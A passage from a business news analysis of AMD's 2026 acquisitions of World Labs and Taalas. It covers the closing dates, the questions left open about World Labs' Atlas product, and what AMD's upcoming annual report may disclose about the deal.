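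AMD announced on Monday, November 16, that the acquisition had closed one business day earlier. Su said that building the infrastructure for more advanced AI "requires us to optimize compute platforms and models together" (EconoTimes). AMD had made the same co-design argument in September. AMD also confirmed Li's appointment.

In the accounts by EconoTimes and Evertiq, AMD gave no dates for new models or jointly designed chips. It also didn't say whether World Labs would keep its name, whether Atlas would move to AMD's GPUs, or which models AMD would publish. These decisions mattered most immediately to customers who had just started paying for Atlas.

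The purchase of Taalas closed on November 17, so AMD completed its two largest acquisitions of 2026 within five days. Both acquired teams need time from AMD's GPU engineers, who are busy delivering the first Helios racks to customers.

By early December, AMD had owned World Labs for only three weeks. The first technical results will most likely come from software. A published comparison of Atlas's speed on an Instinct GPU and on a comparable Nvidia chip would be the clearest early evidence that the two teams are working well together.

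AMD's annual report, due around February 2027, should give initial financial details of the acquisition. If AMD assigns most of the price to goodwill, as it did with Silo AI, that would support the view that it was mainly paying for the researchers.

The report may not reveal World Labs' revenue. US securities rules generally require a buyer to publish the target's own financial statements only when the purchase exceeds 20 percent of the buyer's size on at least one of several measures. The price AMD paid was less than 1 percent of its market value, and World Labs' assets and losses were probably also far below the threshold.
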